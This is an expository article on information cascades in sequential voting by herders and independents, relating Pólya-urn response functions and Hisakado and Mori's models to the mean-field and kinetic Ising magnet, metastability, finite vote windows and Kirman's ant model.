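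On a graph of the response function, the diagonal is the line where the response equals the share. Where the curve lies above the diagonal, the probability that the next vote is correct is higher than the current share of correct votes, so the share tends to rise. Where the curve lies below, the share tends to fall. If the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below, which urn theorists call a *downcrossing*, the share moves towards the crossing from both sides, and the fixed point is stable. At an *upcrossing*, where the curve passes from below to above, the share moves away on both sides.

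Renlund explains why chance doesn't change this outcome, using a method that Robbins and Monro developed in 1951 for finding the root of a function from noisy measurements. The t-th vote moves the share by an amount of order 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all votes is infinite, so a steady push in one direction can carry the share any distance. The random errors have variances of order 1/t², which have a finite sum. After enough votes, the remaining errors are too small to reverse a steady push, so the share can't settle where there is such a push. At an upcrossing the push is zero, but even a tiny random error restores it, and it then drives the share further away.

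The Pólya urn fits the rule as a borderline case. Its response function is the diagonal, so every share is a fixed point with slope 1, and the share has no tendency to rise or fall.

A second stable point creates the two-peak phase. In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur used this possibility to explain *lock-in*, in which one technology or product takes over a market without necessarily being better than its rivals. According to Hino and colleagues, Arthur's explanation depends on products becoming more attractive as more people adopt them. His S-shaped response function has two stable points, and chance among the early adopters decides which point the market approaches.

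For the curve to have two downcrossings, it must get from below the diagonal to above it between them, so somewhere it must be steeper than the diagonal. Independents don't react to the vote count, so the slope of f is only p times the slope of the herders' rule. The herders' rule must therefore have a slope above 1/p somewhere, which means herders have to exaggerate differences in the vote share. The analog herders' rule has a slope of exactly 1, so f is a straight line of slope p that meets the diagonal only at q. For digital herders, the jump at z = 1/2 acts like an infinite slope. When p is above p_c, the jump is an upcrossing between two downcrossings, which are the z₋ and z₊ of the random-walk argument.

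One of Pemantle's examples lies between these two rules. The next ball takes the majority colour among three balls drawn at random from the urn, with each ball put back before the next draw. A herder who followed the majority of three randomly chosen earlier votes would be correct with probability

3z² − 2z³.

The slope of this curve reaches 1.5 in the middle. If everyone votes this way, the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1, and the voters end up almost unanimous. If a share 1 − p of the voters are independents with q = 0.6, the response function is (1 − p) × 0.6 + p(3z² − 2z³), and a second stable point appears when p reaches about 0.78.

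| What herders do (q = 0.6) | Steepest slope of their rule | Share of herders at which the curve first meets the diagonal at or below 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in proportion to the votes | 1 | none below 100 percent |
| Follow the majority of three random earlier votes | 1.5 | 78 percent |
| Follow the majority of all earlier votes | infinite | 17 percent |

### Touchpoints

At the critical share of herders, the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it, at z = 0.31 in the example with three sampled votes. The curve lies above the diagonal on both sides of that point, so the vote share tends to rise towards the point from below and away from it from above. Such a *touchpoint* is stable on one side and unstable on the other. Hill and colleagues asked whether an urn can settle at one.

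Pemantle (1991), in *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?*, showed that whether the share can settle at a touchpoint depends on how strong the push is on the stable side. Suppose that close to the touchpoint on that side, the difference between response and share is k times the remaining distance. The share can settle there if k is below 1/2, but not if k is above 1/2.

The threshold is k = 1/2 because the push alone would make the remaining distance shrink as t⁻ᵏ, while the random errors still to come after vote t add up to something of order 1/√t. If k is below 1/2, the distance shrinks more slowly than the errors, so the share can keep approaching the touchpoint without ever crossing it. If k is above 1/2, the stronger push brings the share close so quickly that a random error eventually carries it over to the unstable side, where the push drives it away.

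A smooth curve that touches the diagonal without crossing it has the same slope as the diagonal at that touchpoint, so k is zero and the share can settle there. With three sampled votes and p at its critical value, some lines of voters therefore end with only 31 percent correct votes. For smooth response functions, *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) allows only fixed points with a slope of at most 1, and a touchpoint satisfies this rule because its slope is exactly 1.

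Digital herders at p_c give the opposite result. Their response is always 1/2 when z is below 1/2, so the difference between response and share equals the full distance from the share to 1/2. This makes k equal to 1, so the line can't settle at a share of 1/2.

### The slope at a stable point

Close to a stable point, any smooth response function f is nearly a straight line, so the laws for analog herders apply there too, with the slope of f at that point in place of p. The variance around the stable point falls as 1/t if the slope is below 1/2, as (log t)/t if it is exactly 1/2, and as t²ᵐ⁻² if it is a value m between 1/2 and 1.

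The change at slope 1/2 is the *super-normal transition*, which Hisakado and Mori distinguish from the information cascade transition. The name describes how the variance of the lead grows. This variance is 4t² times that of the share. In an ordinary random walk it grows in proportion to t, which physicists call normal diffusion. When the slope m is above 1/2 it grows as t²ᵐ, which they call super diffusion.

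For analog herders, the slope at the only stable point is p, so they have a super-normal transition at p = 1/2 (unless q = 1) but no information cascade transition below p = 1. Digital herders have an information cascade transition but no super-normal transition. Both steps of their response function are flat, so the slope at each stable point is zero and the share always settles at the normal speed, even in lines that end with a wrong majority.

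A smooth S-shaped rule can produce both transitions, and lines in the same population can converge at different speeds near the good and bad equilibria. With 80 percent herders who sample three votes and q = 0.6, the good equilibrium is at a share of 0.90, where the slope is 0.45, and the bad one is at 0.22, where the slope is 0.81. Lines near the good equilibrium need about ten times as many votes to reduce the variance to a tenth, while lines near the bad one need more than 400 times as many. Convergence to the bad equilibrium is slow because that equilibrium has only just appeared. A smooth curve has a slope of 1 where it first touches the diagonal, and the slope at the equilibrium falls below 1/2 only after the share of herders increases further.

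## In what sense is this an Ising transition?

In 2012, Hisakado and Mori gave herders a smooth S-shaped copying rule and found that the long-run vote shares solve the standard equation for a magnet. When independents guess, the voters and the magnet also behave alike. When independents are right more often than not, the equations still match, but one of the solutions behaves differently in the two systems.

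### A magnet made of two-valued spins

In the Ising model, which Wilhelm Lenz and his student Ernst Ising devised in the 1920s, each atom has a *spin* that is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). Two spins have a lower energy when they agree than when they disagree, by an amount set by the *coupling* J. An external magnetic *field* B lowers the energy of up spins. The probability of an arrangement with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T), where T is the *temperature*. The spins are nearly always in a low-energy arrangement when T is low, and all arrangements are about equally likely when T is high.

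Kadanoff begins with a single spin in a field. With h = B/T, its up and down states have weights eʰ and e⁻ʰ, so its average value is

(eʰ − e⁻ʰ) / (eʰ + e⁻ʰ) = tanh h.

This function, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through zero with slope 1. A weak field moves the spin's average value slightly away from zero, and a strong one brings it close to −1 or +1.

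The other spins act on this one like an additional field. Suppose that all N spins interact equally with one another, each pair with strength J/N, and let m be the average of all the spins. The others then contribute a field of Jm, and the average of our spin is tanh((Jm + B)/T). But it is a spin like any other, so its average must also be m. Writing K for J/T gives the *mean-field equation*

m = tanh(Km + h).

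This is an approximation in an ordinary material, where each spin interacts with only a few neighbours, because it replaces fluctuating neighbours with their average. It is exact for infinitely many spins in the Curie–Weiss model, where every spin interacts with every other. *Curie-Weiss magnet* (Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski, 2013) derives it for that model by summing over all arrangements of the spins, without assuming any average in advance.

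The mean-field approximation can fail badly. Ising showed in his thesis that a chain of spins, each coupled only to the next, has no transition above absolute zero, because heat always breaks the alignment somewhere. The mean-field equation predicts a transition anyway, as *Applications of Physics and Mathematics to Social Science* (2008) warns readers who want to borrow it. The all-to-all magnet is a closer comparison for these voters than the chain, even though they also stand in a line, because each voter sees the whole record and not just the previous vote.

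Without a field, the mean-field equation becomes m = tanh(Km). If K is at most 1, the curve tanh(Km) starts out no steeper than the diagonal and meets it only at m = 0. If K is above 1, meaning the coupling exceeds the temperature, the curve starts out steeper and then flattens, so it also meets the diagonal at two opposite values, m₀ and −m₀. These two solutions are stable and zero is not, so the magnet orders.

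### The voting equation

A *tanh herder* who sees a share z of correct votes chooses the correct option with probability

½[1 + tanh λ(z − ½)].

The steepness λ determines how strongly the herder reacts to a majority. Hisakado and Mori take λ = 3.8 from their laboratory experiments. At that value, a herder joins a 60 percent majority with probability 0.68, a 75 percent majority with probability 0.87 and a unanimous one with probability 0.98. As λ grows without limit, the tanh herder becomes a digital herder. At λ = 2, its response has a slope of 1 at an even split, so it resembles an analog herder there, but it reacts less than an analog herder to lopsided votes.

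An appendix to the 2012 paper gives a partial justification for the rule. Suppose a herder believes that all earlier voters were independents, each right with the same probability of, say, 0.6. By Bayes' theorem, each vote by which an option leads multiplies the odds that it is correct by 1.5. The resulting probability that an option is correct has the tanh form, and the herder would choose each option with that probability. But the steepness λ would be proportional to the number of votes, reaching about 4 after ten votes and 41 after a hundred, so this herder would soon become digital. Keeping λ constant requires the assumption that people respond to the percentage of votes and disregard the total number, which doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem.

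The long-run shares take only a few lines to find. Let v be the herders' *net lean*, the probability that a herder votes correctly minus the probability that he or she votes wrongly. It is 1 if all herders vote correctly and −1 if all vote wrongly. For tanh herders who see the share z,

v = tanh λ(z − ½).

A share can last only if it reproduces itself. Independents contribute (1 − p)q to it and herders p(1 + v)/2, so

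z = (1 − p)q + p(1 + v)/2, or z − ½ = ½[pv + (2q − 1)(1 − p)].

Substituting this into the previous equation gives the form in which Hisakado and Mori state it:

v = tanh[(pλ/2)(v + (2q − 1)(1 − p)/p)].

They reached it by a longer route, through a differential equation with random noise for the lead, and recognized the magnet's equation.

| | Magnet | Line of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | m = tanh(Km + h) | v = tanh[(pλ/2)(v + (2q − 1)(1 − p)/p)] |
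| Unknown | average spin, m | herders' net lean, v |
| Coupling over temperature | K = J/T | pλ/2 |
| Field over temperature | h = B/T | (λ/2)(2q − 1)(1 − p) |
| No field | B = 0 | q = 1/2, or no independents |
| Solution along the field | m positive | good equilibrium |
| Solution against the field | m negative | bad equilibrium |

One can also separate the temperature from the coupling and the field by setting J = p, B = (2q − 1)(1 − p) and T = 2/λ, which turns one equation into the other. The coupling is then the share of herders, since only herders respond to others' votes. The field is the surplus of correct over wrong votes from the independents. The temperature measures the herders' indecision, and digital herders correspond to a magnet at absolute zero.

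Each new herder replaces an independent, so adding herders strengthens the coupling and weakens the field. Both changes make a wrong majority easier to sustain. Adding herders therefore differs from cooling a magnet in a constant field.

The resemblance extends to how the two systems approach their final states. Ma, Sudakow and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of feedback Ising model*, let the spins of an all-to-all magnet flip one at a time, at rates that depend on the average of the others. For infinitely many spins and no field, the average then follows

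dm/dt = −m + tanh(Km).

In the voting model, the t-th vote closes on average 1/t of the gap between the current share and the response to it. With time measured as the logarithm of the number of votes, the average lean of all herder votes so far obeys the same equation as the magnet, with the field added when q is above 1/2. One unit of the magnet's time corresponds to a 2.7-fold growth in the number of votes. The magnet's exponential relaxation therefore becomes a power law in the number of votes, as with the analog herders.

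### Independents who only guess

If q = 1/2, independents favour neither option and the field vanishes. The voting equation reduces to v = tanh(pλv/2), and a second stable share appears when pλ/2 exceeds 1. The critical share of herders is

p_c = 2/λ,

or about 0.53 for λ = 3.8. If λ is 2 or less, even a population made up almost entirely of herders stays in the one-peak phase.

Below p_c, every line ends with an even split. Above it, an even split is still a solution but an unstable one, and each line drifts to a majority for one option or the other. The rules treat the two options alike, since the herders react to both in the same way and the independents toss coins, yet the outcome favours one. Physicists call this *spontaneous symmetry breaking*, and it also happens in a magnet that cools without a field. Kadanoff notes that in practice a small stray field usually decides which way the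 magnet points. In a line of voters, the first few votes decide which option gets the majority.

The two majorities separate quickly. Just above the critical point, v is close to √(3(p/p_c − 1)), the same square-root law that gives the magnetization of the Curie–Weiss magnet near its critical temperature. At λ = 3.8, the possible shares are 57 and 43 percent when p = 0.54, just over one percentage point above p_c, and 77 and 23 percent when p = 0.7.

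The speed of settling depends on the slope of the response function at the stable share. This slope is (pλ/2)(1 − v²), and the speed changes where it equals 1/2. Below p_c, v is zero, so the change comes at p = 1/λ. Above p_c, the slope falls back as the two shares move apart and reaches 1/2 again at a second point. Hisakado and Mori approximated tanh x by x − x³/3, which makes the slope 3 − pλ and puts this point at p = 2.5/λ. Solving the original equations instead gives about 2.73/λ. For λ = 4, the two values are 0.625 and 0.684, and the paper gives 0.675 in its discussion of simulations.

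These boundaries make up the phase diagram for q = 1/2.

| Share of herders, p | Range for λ = 3.8 | Long-run share of correct votes | Speed of settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/λ | below 0.26 | 1/2 | normal |
| 1/λ to 2/λ | 0.26 to 0.53 | 1/2 | slow |
| 2/λ to 2.73/λ | 0.53 to 0.72 | one of two, symmetric about 1/2 | slow |
| above 2.73/λ | above 0.72 | one of two, symmetric about 1/2 | normal |

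In the plane of λ and p, the boundaries are three curves along which p falls as λ rises. They start at p = 1, with the first change of speed at λ = 1, the information cascade transition at λ = 2 and the second change of speed at λ = 2.73. The slow region lies on both sides of the cascade transition.

Hisakado and Mori checked the diagram for λ = 4 by calculating the exact distribution of votes in lines of up to 100,000 people. As expected, the variance fell more and more slowly as p approached 0.5. Above 0.5, the normal speed returned at a larger p than their theory predicted. They attribute this to the limited length of the lines, which is plausible because two peaks close together take a very long time to separate cleanly.

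### Independents who know something

With q = 0.6 and λ = 3.8, the coupling term K is 1.9p and the field term h is 0.38(1 − p). The equation always has a solution along the field. To see when one against the field appears, we can solve the magnet's equation for h:

h = artanh(m) − Km,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For K above 1, the right-hand side has a peak at a negative value of m, namely −√(1 − 1/K). The height of that peak is the strongest field in which an opposed solution can exist:

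h_t = K√(1 − 1/K) − artanh √(1 − 1/K).

Kochmański and colleagues derive this *limiting field* for the magnet. Applying their result to voters with p = 0.69 gives a limit of 0.106. The independents' field is 0.118, which is too strong for a wrong majority to last. At p = 0.70, the limit is 0.116 and the field is 0.114, so a wrong majority can last. The limit and the field are equal at p = 0.699, which is therefore p_c.

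| Share of herders, p | K | h | Good equilibrium | Unstable share | Bad equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.72 | none | none |
| 0.6 | 1.14 | 0.15 | 0.77 | none | none |
| 0.7 | 1.33 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 1.52 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 1.71 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The bad equilibrium appears at a share of 0.36, far from the good one at 0.82. When q = 1/2, a single peak instead splits in two, and the halves gradually move apart. Hisakado and Mori compare the first case to a new particle appearing at a distance from the existing one, and the second to a particle dividing.

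The critical point p_c rises from 0.53 to 0.57 if the independents are right just 51 percent of the time. This is because the limiting field is tiny when K is only slightly above 1, so even a weak field rules out an opposed solution.

The result for digital herders follows when λ becomes infinite. The tanh is then +1 if its argument is positive and −1 if it is negative. A lean of v = −1 reproduces itself if

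−p + (2q − 1)(1 − p) < 0,

which is the same as p > 1 − 1/(2q). In the magnet's terms, the temperature is zero, and the opposed state survives as long as the coupling is stronger than the field.

Herders have to be extremely decisive before that formula becomes accurate. Solving the condition numerically gives these critical shares:

| Steepness, λ | p_c for q = 0.5 | p_c for q = 0.6 | p_c for q = 0.8 |
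|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 3.8 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| infinite | 0 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

With infinitely many voters, tanh herders, who copy hesitantly, can produce higher accuracy than digital herders. Digital herders with q = 0.6 never raise mean accuracy above 67 percent. With tanh herders at λ = 3.8, a population that is 69 percent herders is still in the one-peak phase, and 82 percent of its votes are correct.

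In any real group, a wrong majority just below p_c would look as permanent as one above it, because correcting it would take too many votes. If 30 percent of the votes so far are correct and the share then follows its average course, without random fluctuations, the total number of votes must grow about 26-fold to reach an even split when half the voters are herders, about 300-fold when 60 percent are, and more than ten trillion-fold when 69 percent are. At 69 percent, the response curve nearly touches the diagonal, and the share changes very slowly as it passes through the narrow gap between them.

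The field also gives the two equilibria different speeds. At q = 0.6 and λ = 3.8, the good equilibrium is slow only when p is between about 0.41 and 0.50, and even there the slope barely exceeds 1/2. At λ = 4 it is never slow. The bad equilibrium is slow from when it first appears until p reaches about 0.79. Hisakado and Mori's phase diagram for q = 0.8 also has separate speed boundaries for the two equilibria.

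### The solution that a magnet gives up

Textbooks discard the opposed solution for a magnet in a field. A system in equilibrium adopts the state with the lowest *free energy*, which is its energy minus the temperature times its entropy. Entropy measures how many arrangements the state comprises. Below the critical temperature, a magnet's free energy has two minima as a function of m. They are equally deep without a field. A field lowers the minimum on its own side, so the opposed one becomes only a local minimum. Kochmański and colleagues conclude that the opposed solutions should be omitted, and Hisakado and Mori agree that only the aligned one is physical for a magnet.

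In the voting model, both solutions are possible outcomes. Digital herders with p = 0.8 and q = 0.6 end with a wrong majority in 47 percent of lines, while the corresponding magnet, at absolute zero, would never be in the opposed state at equilibrium. Hisakado and Mori identify this as the difference between their model and the Ising model.

A real magnet can nevertheless remain in the opposed state for a long time. If it is magnetized downwards, it will usually still point down after someone applies a weak upward field. Bovier, den Hollander and Marello (2021), in *Metastability for Glauber dynamics on the complete graph with coupling disorder*, study an all-to-all magnet in which some spins may couple more strongly than others. They call the deepest valleys other than the lowest one *metastable* states, and prove that these exist only below a critical temperature and only in fields weaker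 than a critical field. If all spins couple equally, this critical field is the limiting field described above.

A magnet leaves a metastable state when enough spins flip by chance to carry it over the ridge between the valleys. Bovier and colleagues show that the average waiting time grows exponentially with the number of spins, at a rate set by the height of the ridge. For a magnet with the same K and h as voters at p = 0.8, q = 0.6 and λ = 3.8, each additional hundred spins multiplies the wait by almost 600. With a thousand spins, the magnet would in practice never leave. The wait is still finite for any finite number of spins, and afterwards the magnet spends nearly all its time aligned with the field. Even with a hundred spins, the odds in favour of the aligned state are several hundred thousand to one.

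A voting record differs from this magnet because it keeps growing. In a magnet with a fixed number of spins, random fluctuations always have the same strength, so there are endless chances for a rare escape. In a line of voters, each new vote shifts the share less than the one before. After t votes, the record is about as hard to overturn as a magnet with t spins. The chance that it ever crosses to the other side shrinks exponentially with t, so the sum of these chances is finite even over an endless line. A line that has reached the bad equilibrium therefore has a positive probability of staying there forever.

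The state quickly becomes very unlikely to reverse. With digital herders, p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, after 100 votes of a wrong run the wrong option typically leads by around 40. By the gambler's ruin formula, the chance of ever returning to a tie is then about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

This also explains why the same equation can give a transition in one system and none in the other. Kochmański and colleagues point out that the magnet's critical point disappears in any field, however weak, since the magnetization then changes smoothly with temperature and is never zero. By the usual equilibrium definition, the magnet corresponding to a voting line with q above 1/2 has no phase transition. At p_c a metastable state appears, which equilibrium theory leaves out because such a state has no weight in equilibrium. Voters can be trapped in it permanently, so its appearance changes the possible outcomes of the vote.

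"Ising transition" is thus accurate in the symmetric case, q = 1/2, where both systems pass from one stable state to two equivalent ones at K = 1. When the independents are better informed, the voting model shares the magnet's equation and the boundary at which an opposed state appears, but not the magnet's equilibrium behaviour. Hisakado and Mori made the same distinction in their later paper, *Information cascade, Kirman's ant colony model, and kinetic Ising model*, which also describes how voters would reach only the good equilibrium if the visible record lengthened slowly enough.

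## What changes when voters see only some of the earlier votes?

Digital herders who see every earlier vote can stay wrong forever, because the first votes never leave the record. If they see only the r most recent votes, the first votes soon drop out of view, and a wrong majority always ends eventually, provided some voters are independents. Hisakado and Mori at first concluded otherwise but later corrected themselves. A wrong majority can again last forever if each herder consults a few voters from anywhere in the record, even as few as three.

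### The latest r votes

With r = 1, each herder repeats the previous vote and is therefore right as often as the average voter. As with analog herders, the long-run share of correct votes, z, is then q for every p below 1. Copying makes runs of equal votes longer without changing z. The same holds for r = 2, because a herder who sees one vote for each option tosses a coin.

For longer windows, Hisakado and Mori (2011) used a mean-field approximation that treats the r visible votes as independent draws, each correct with probability z. For odd r, a herder is right with probability Ω(z), the chance that most of the draws are correct, and the long-run share of correct votes must satisfy z = (1 − p)q + pΩ(z). These are Curty and Marsili's equations, with r in place of their sample size K. For r ≥ 3, they have two stable solutions once p is large enough, and Hisakado and Mori concluded that every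 window of three or more votes has an information cascade transition.

The approximation fitted their simulations poorly. For r = 3 and q = 0.6, it gave a critical share of herders of 0.78, with 89 percent correct votes at that point, while the simulations suggested 0.74 and 65 percent. Hisakado and Mori noted that the approximation ignores how the voting begins and wrongly treats the voters as independent of one another, and called it inadequate for finite windows.

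The second flaw was fatal. People who vote close together cast similar votes, because the herders among them have seen nearly the same earlier votes. A few independents in a row can therefore reverse the majority in the window, even if the share of correct votes in the full record barely changes.

In *Information cascade, Kirman's ant colony model, and kinetic Ising model*, Hisakado and Mori withdrew the earlier conclusion and showed that no finite window has a transition. A window of r votes has only 2ʳ possible patterns. If independents sometimes err, any pattern can turn into any other within r votes, with a probability that doesn't shrink as the line grows. The line therefore keeps returning to every pattern, and the fraction of time it spends in each approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on the first votes. All lines approach the same share of correct votes, although the visible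 majority keeps changing.

The contrast with full visibility is greatest when independents are always right (q = 1). If 80 percent of voters are herders who see every earlier vote, one line in three stays wrong forever. If herders see only a finite window of votes, however large, enough independents eventually vote in a row to give that window a correct majority. Everyone votes correctly from then on, so every line ends up right.

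### How often the majority changes

Each vote is correct with probability (1 − p)q while the visible majority is wrong, and wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) while it is right. Hisakado and Mori estimate the two switching rates as the chance that r votes with these probabilities produce a majority for the other side:

- a = Ω((1 − p)q) for a switch from wrong to right
- b = Ω((1 − p)(1 − q)) for a switch from right to wrong

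For r = 5, p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, which gives

a = 10(0.3)³(0.7)² + 5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.163

b = 10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058.

In the long run, the visible majority switches from wrong to right as often as from right to wrong. If it is right for a fraction w of the time, then (1 − w)a = wb, so w = a/(a + b), or about 0.74. Herders are therefore right about 74 percent of the time, and overall accuracy is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.74, or about 0.67. In Hisakado and Mori's simulation, overall accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 after some 200 votes.

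A longer window makes both kinds of switch rarer. If each vote is correct with probability 0.3, the share of correct votes in a long window is nearly always close to 0.3, and the chance that it exceeds one half falls exponentially with r. Apart from slowly varying factors, a falls as 0.917ʳ and b as 0.8ʳ. Ten more visible votes multiply the wait for a wrong majority to end by about 2.4, and the wait for a correct one to end by about 9. The second wait grows faster, so the majority is correct for a growing fraction of the time as the window lengthens.

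When almost everybody is a herder, the visible votes are nearly always unanimous, and overturning them takes (r + 1)/2 contrary independents in quick succession. The ratio a/b then approaches

(q/(1 − q)) raised to the power (r + 1)/2.

For r = 3, herders are therefore right with probability q²/(q² + (1 − q)²). The same formula gave the probability of a correct cascade in the simplified urn model, where a lead of two signals also decides the outcome.

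### A magnet whose spins take turns

The absence of a transition also follows from an exact match with a magnet. The Ising model by itself only assigns probabilities to arrangements of spins. A *kinetic* Ising model adds a rule for how the spins change over time. In the version that Hisakado and Mori use, there are r + 1 spins, and every pair has the same coupling J. The match takes four steps:

1. Pick one spin and ignore its present value. Let D be the number of up spins minus the number of down spins among the other r.
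2. Set the chosen spin to up with probability ½[1 + tanh(JD/T)], where T is the temperature, and otherwise to down. Repeating this with one spin after another brings the magnet to its ordinary equilibrium.
3. Compare this with a tanh herder, who votes correctly with probability ½[1 + tanh λ(z − ½)] when a share z of the r visible votes is correct. Since z − ½ equals D/(2r), where D is now the lead of the correct option in the window, the two rules agree if J/T = λ/(2r).
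4. Instead of picking spins at random, update them in a fixed order, from the first to the last and then from the first again.

With r = 3, for example, there are four spins. Voter 5 sees the choices of voters 2, 3 and 4, held in spins 2, 3 and 4, and then resets spin 1, which held voter 1's choice. Voter 6 then sees the choices of voters 3, 4 and 5 and resets spin 2. Each update replaces the vote that has just dropped out of the window, so the sequence of updates is identical to the sequence of votes in a line made up entirely of tanh herders.

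A magnet with finitely many spins has no phase transition, so neither does a line of voters who each see only a finite number, r, of the earlier votes. When r is infinite, the correspondence between voters and spins leads to the mean-field Ising equation, which Hisakado and Mori had earlier derived for voters who see every earlier vote. They also extend the correspondence to more than two options, using the Potts model, whose spins can take more than two values.

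The same reasoning gives exact results for digital herders mixed with independents, because their response also depends only on how many of the visible votes are correct. Suppose one of r + 1 consecutive votes far down the line has chance f of being correct, given the other r. An arrangement with that vote correct is then f/(1 − f) times as likely as the same arrangement with it wrong.

For r = 5, p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the chance f is 0.3 or 0.8. In a group of six votes, each of the first three correct ones therefore contributes a factor of 0.3/0.7, and each further one a factor of 0.8/0.2. Multiplying by the number of possible orders gives these relative weights:

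| Correct votes among six | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative weight | 1.00 | 2.57 | 2.76 | 1.57 | 4.72 | 7.56 | 5.04 |

The average is 3.95 correct votes out of six, an accuracy of 0.659. This is closer to the simulation than the estimate of 0.67 is. The weights have two peaks, at two and five correct votes, and the line moves back and forth between them.

These weights also show how long each majority lasts. With r = 5, a wrong visible majority lasts 15 votes on average and a correct one 38. Switches are less than half as frequent as the rates a and b imply, because consecutive windows share all but one vote. The estimate of accuracy is still good because it depends only on the ratio of the rates. The next table gives exact values for other windows, again with p = 0.5 and q = 0.6.

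| Visible votes, r | Long-run accuracy | Average length of a wrong majority, in votes | Average length of a correct majority, in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 15 | 38 |
| 11 | 0.72 | 43 | 230 |
| 21 | 0.78 | 150 | 3,100 |
| 51 | 0.80 | 3,300 | 3.9 million |
| 101 | 0.80 | 370,000 | about 400 billion |
| all | 0.61 | endless in 38 percent of lines | endless in the others |

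### Why 21 votes seemed better than all of them

In their 2011 simulations of 10,000 votes with q = 0.6, Hisakado and Mori varied the share of herders to find the highest accuracy each window could reach. The best window was r = 21. They concluded that too much information leads herders into mistakes, and noted that fish in a school respond only to their neighbours. They also suggested that ants benefit because their scent trails evaporate quickly, which corresponds to a small r.

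The table suggests that the number 21 depends instead on the length of the line. With r = 21, a wrong majority lasts about 150 votes, so a line of 10,000 votes has ample time to correct it. With r = 101, a wrong majority lasts far longer than the simulation, so lines that begin with one usually still have it at the end, which keeps the average low. In a line of many millions of votes, a window of 101 would do better than one of 21.

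The best number of earlier votes to show each voter thus depends on how many people vote, which Hisakado and Mori later described as a trade-off between time and accuracy. Showing every earlier vote is an exception, because above p_c adding more voters doesn't offset the disadvantage of full visibility.

### Quenching and annealing

Metalworkers *anneal* a metal by cooling it slowly, so that its atoms can settle into a low-energy arrangement. They *quench* it by cooling it suddenly, which can trap the atoms in a higher-energy one. For voters, lengthening the window has much the same effect as cooling, because more votes must change to change the majority.

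For the Bayesian herder described earlier, the steepness λ is proportional to r, the number of visible votes. The coupling of each pair, J/T = λ/(2r), therefore stays the same as r grows. Each additional visible vote adds another coupling of this strength, so the total pull on each voter grows in proportion to r. A magnet with a fixed total coupling would have to cool in proportion to 1/r to produce the same growth. Hisakado and Mori therefore describe the classic information cascade as the quenching of a kinetic Ising model.

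If every voter sees all earlier votes, the chance of escaping a wrong majority shrinks exponentially with the number of votes so far, so some wrong majorities never end.

If the window instead grows only as c log t (natural logarithm), the chance that a wrong majority ends, which falls exponentially with r, falls only as a power of t. If that power is at most 1, the chances add up to infinity, so every wrong majority eventually ends. Correct majorities end too, but the ratio of time spent with a correct majority to time spent with a wrong one keeps growing. The share of correct votes therefore approaches p + (1 − p)q, its value in the good equilibrium.

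Hisakado and Mori compared several rules in simulations with q = 0.6 and p = 0.5, well above p_c = 1/6:

| Visible votes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| all | levels off at about 0.6 after some 100 votes |
| latest 5 | levels off at about 0.65 after some 200 votes |
| latest 51 | reaches about 0.8 after some 100,000 votes |
| latest 3 log t | rises steadily to 0.8 and is ahead of the window of 51 for the first 100,000 votes |

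With the growing window, a herder sees about 14 votes after the first 100 have been cast, 28 after 10,000 and 41 after a million. The window is short at first, so early wrong majorities end quickly, and it later grows long enough to make wrong majorities rare.

Hisakado and Mori's formula would give 1.24 log t for these values, rather than 3 log t. It assumes that almost everyone is a herder, in which case a longer window blocks switches much more strongly. At p = 0.5 the window can grow faster. With 3 log t, the wait for a wrong majority to end grows roughly as t to the power 0.26, which leaves plenty of time for a switch.

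If the number of earlier votes each voter sees grows slowly, the transition disappears. The long-run share of correct votes then rises steadily with the proportion of herders, p, from 0.6 without herders towards 1, whereas mean accuracy peaks at 0.67 when voters see every earlier vote. A wrong majority eventually reverses, just as a magnet in equilibrium leaves the state opposed to the field. This takes longer the closer p is to 1, because only independents can end a wrong majority. Someone must also control how many earlier votes each voter sees.

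### Kirman's ants

Analog herders with a finite window lead to an older model, which the economist Alan Kirman published in 1993. Carro, Toral and San Miguel (2013), in *Signal amplification in an agent-based herding model*, describe the experiments behind it. Entomologists offered an ant colony two identical food sources at the same distance from the nest. Most of the ants gathered at one source, and occasionally the majority moved to the other. The same thing happened with two identical paths to a single source.

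In Kirman's model, as Carro and colleagues formulate it, an ant switches source on its own at one rate, and each ant at the other source recruits it at a second rate. If the first rate is larger, the colony is most often split evenly. If it is smaller, most ants are usually at one source. If the rates are equal, every split is equally likely.

The r visible votes correspond to r ants. When a wrong vote drops out of the window and a correct one enters, it is as if an ant moved to the other source. Independents correspond to ants that switch on their own, and analog herders to ants that follow a recruiter. In the ant model a random ant moves, while in the window the oldest vote always leaves, but this difference doesn't affect the long-run distribution.

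The number of correct votes in the window then follows a *beta-binomial distribution*, in which each vote is correct with the same probability, itself drawn at random from a beta distribution. For q = 1/2 it has two peaks, at opposite ends, if

r(1 − p) < 2p,

which means that an average window contains fewer than about two independents. For r = 10, this requires more than 83 percent herders, and for r = 100 more than 98 percent.

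These two peaks describe what a single voter is likely to see. The majority in the window keeps changing, and the share of correct votes in the whole record still approaches q, so this is not a two-peak phase.

Longer windows affect analog and digital herders in opposite ways. At a fixed p, a longer window contains more independents. With analog herders, the share of correct votes in the window then moves closer to q, and the two peaks survive only if the share of independents falls as 1/r. According to Carro and colleagues, the original version of Kirman's model has a similar weakness because its fluctuations fade as the population grows. With digital herders and p above p_c, a longer window separates the two majorities more firmly.

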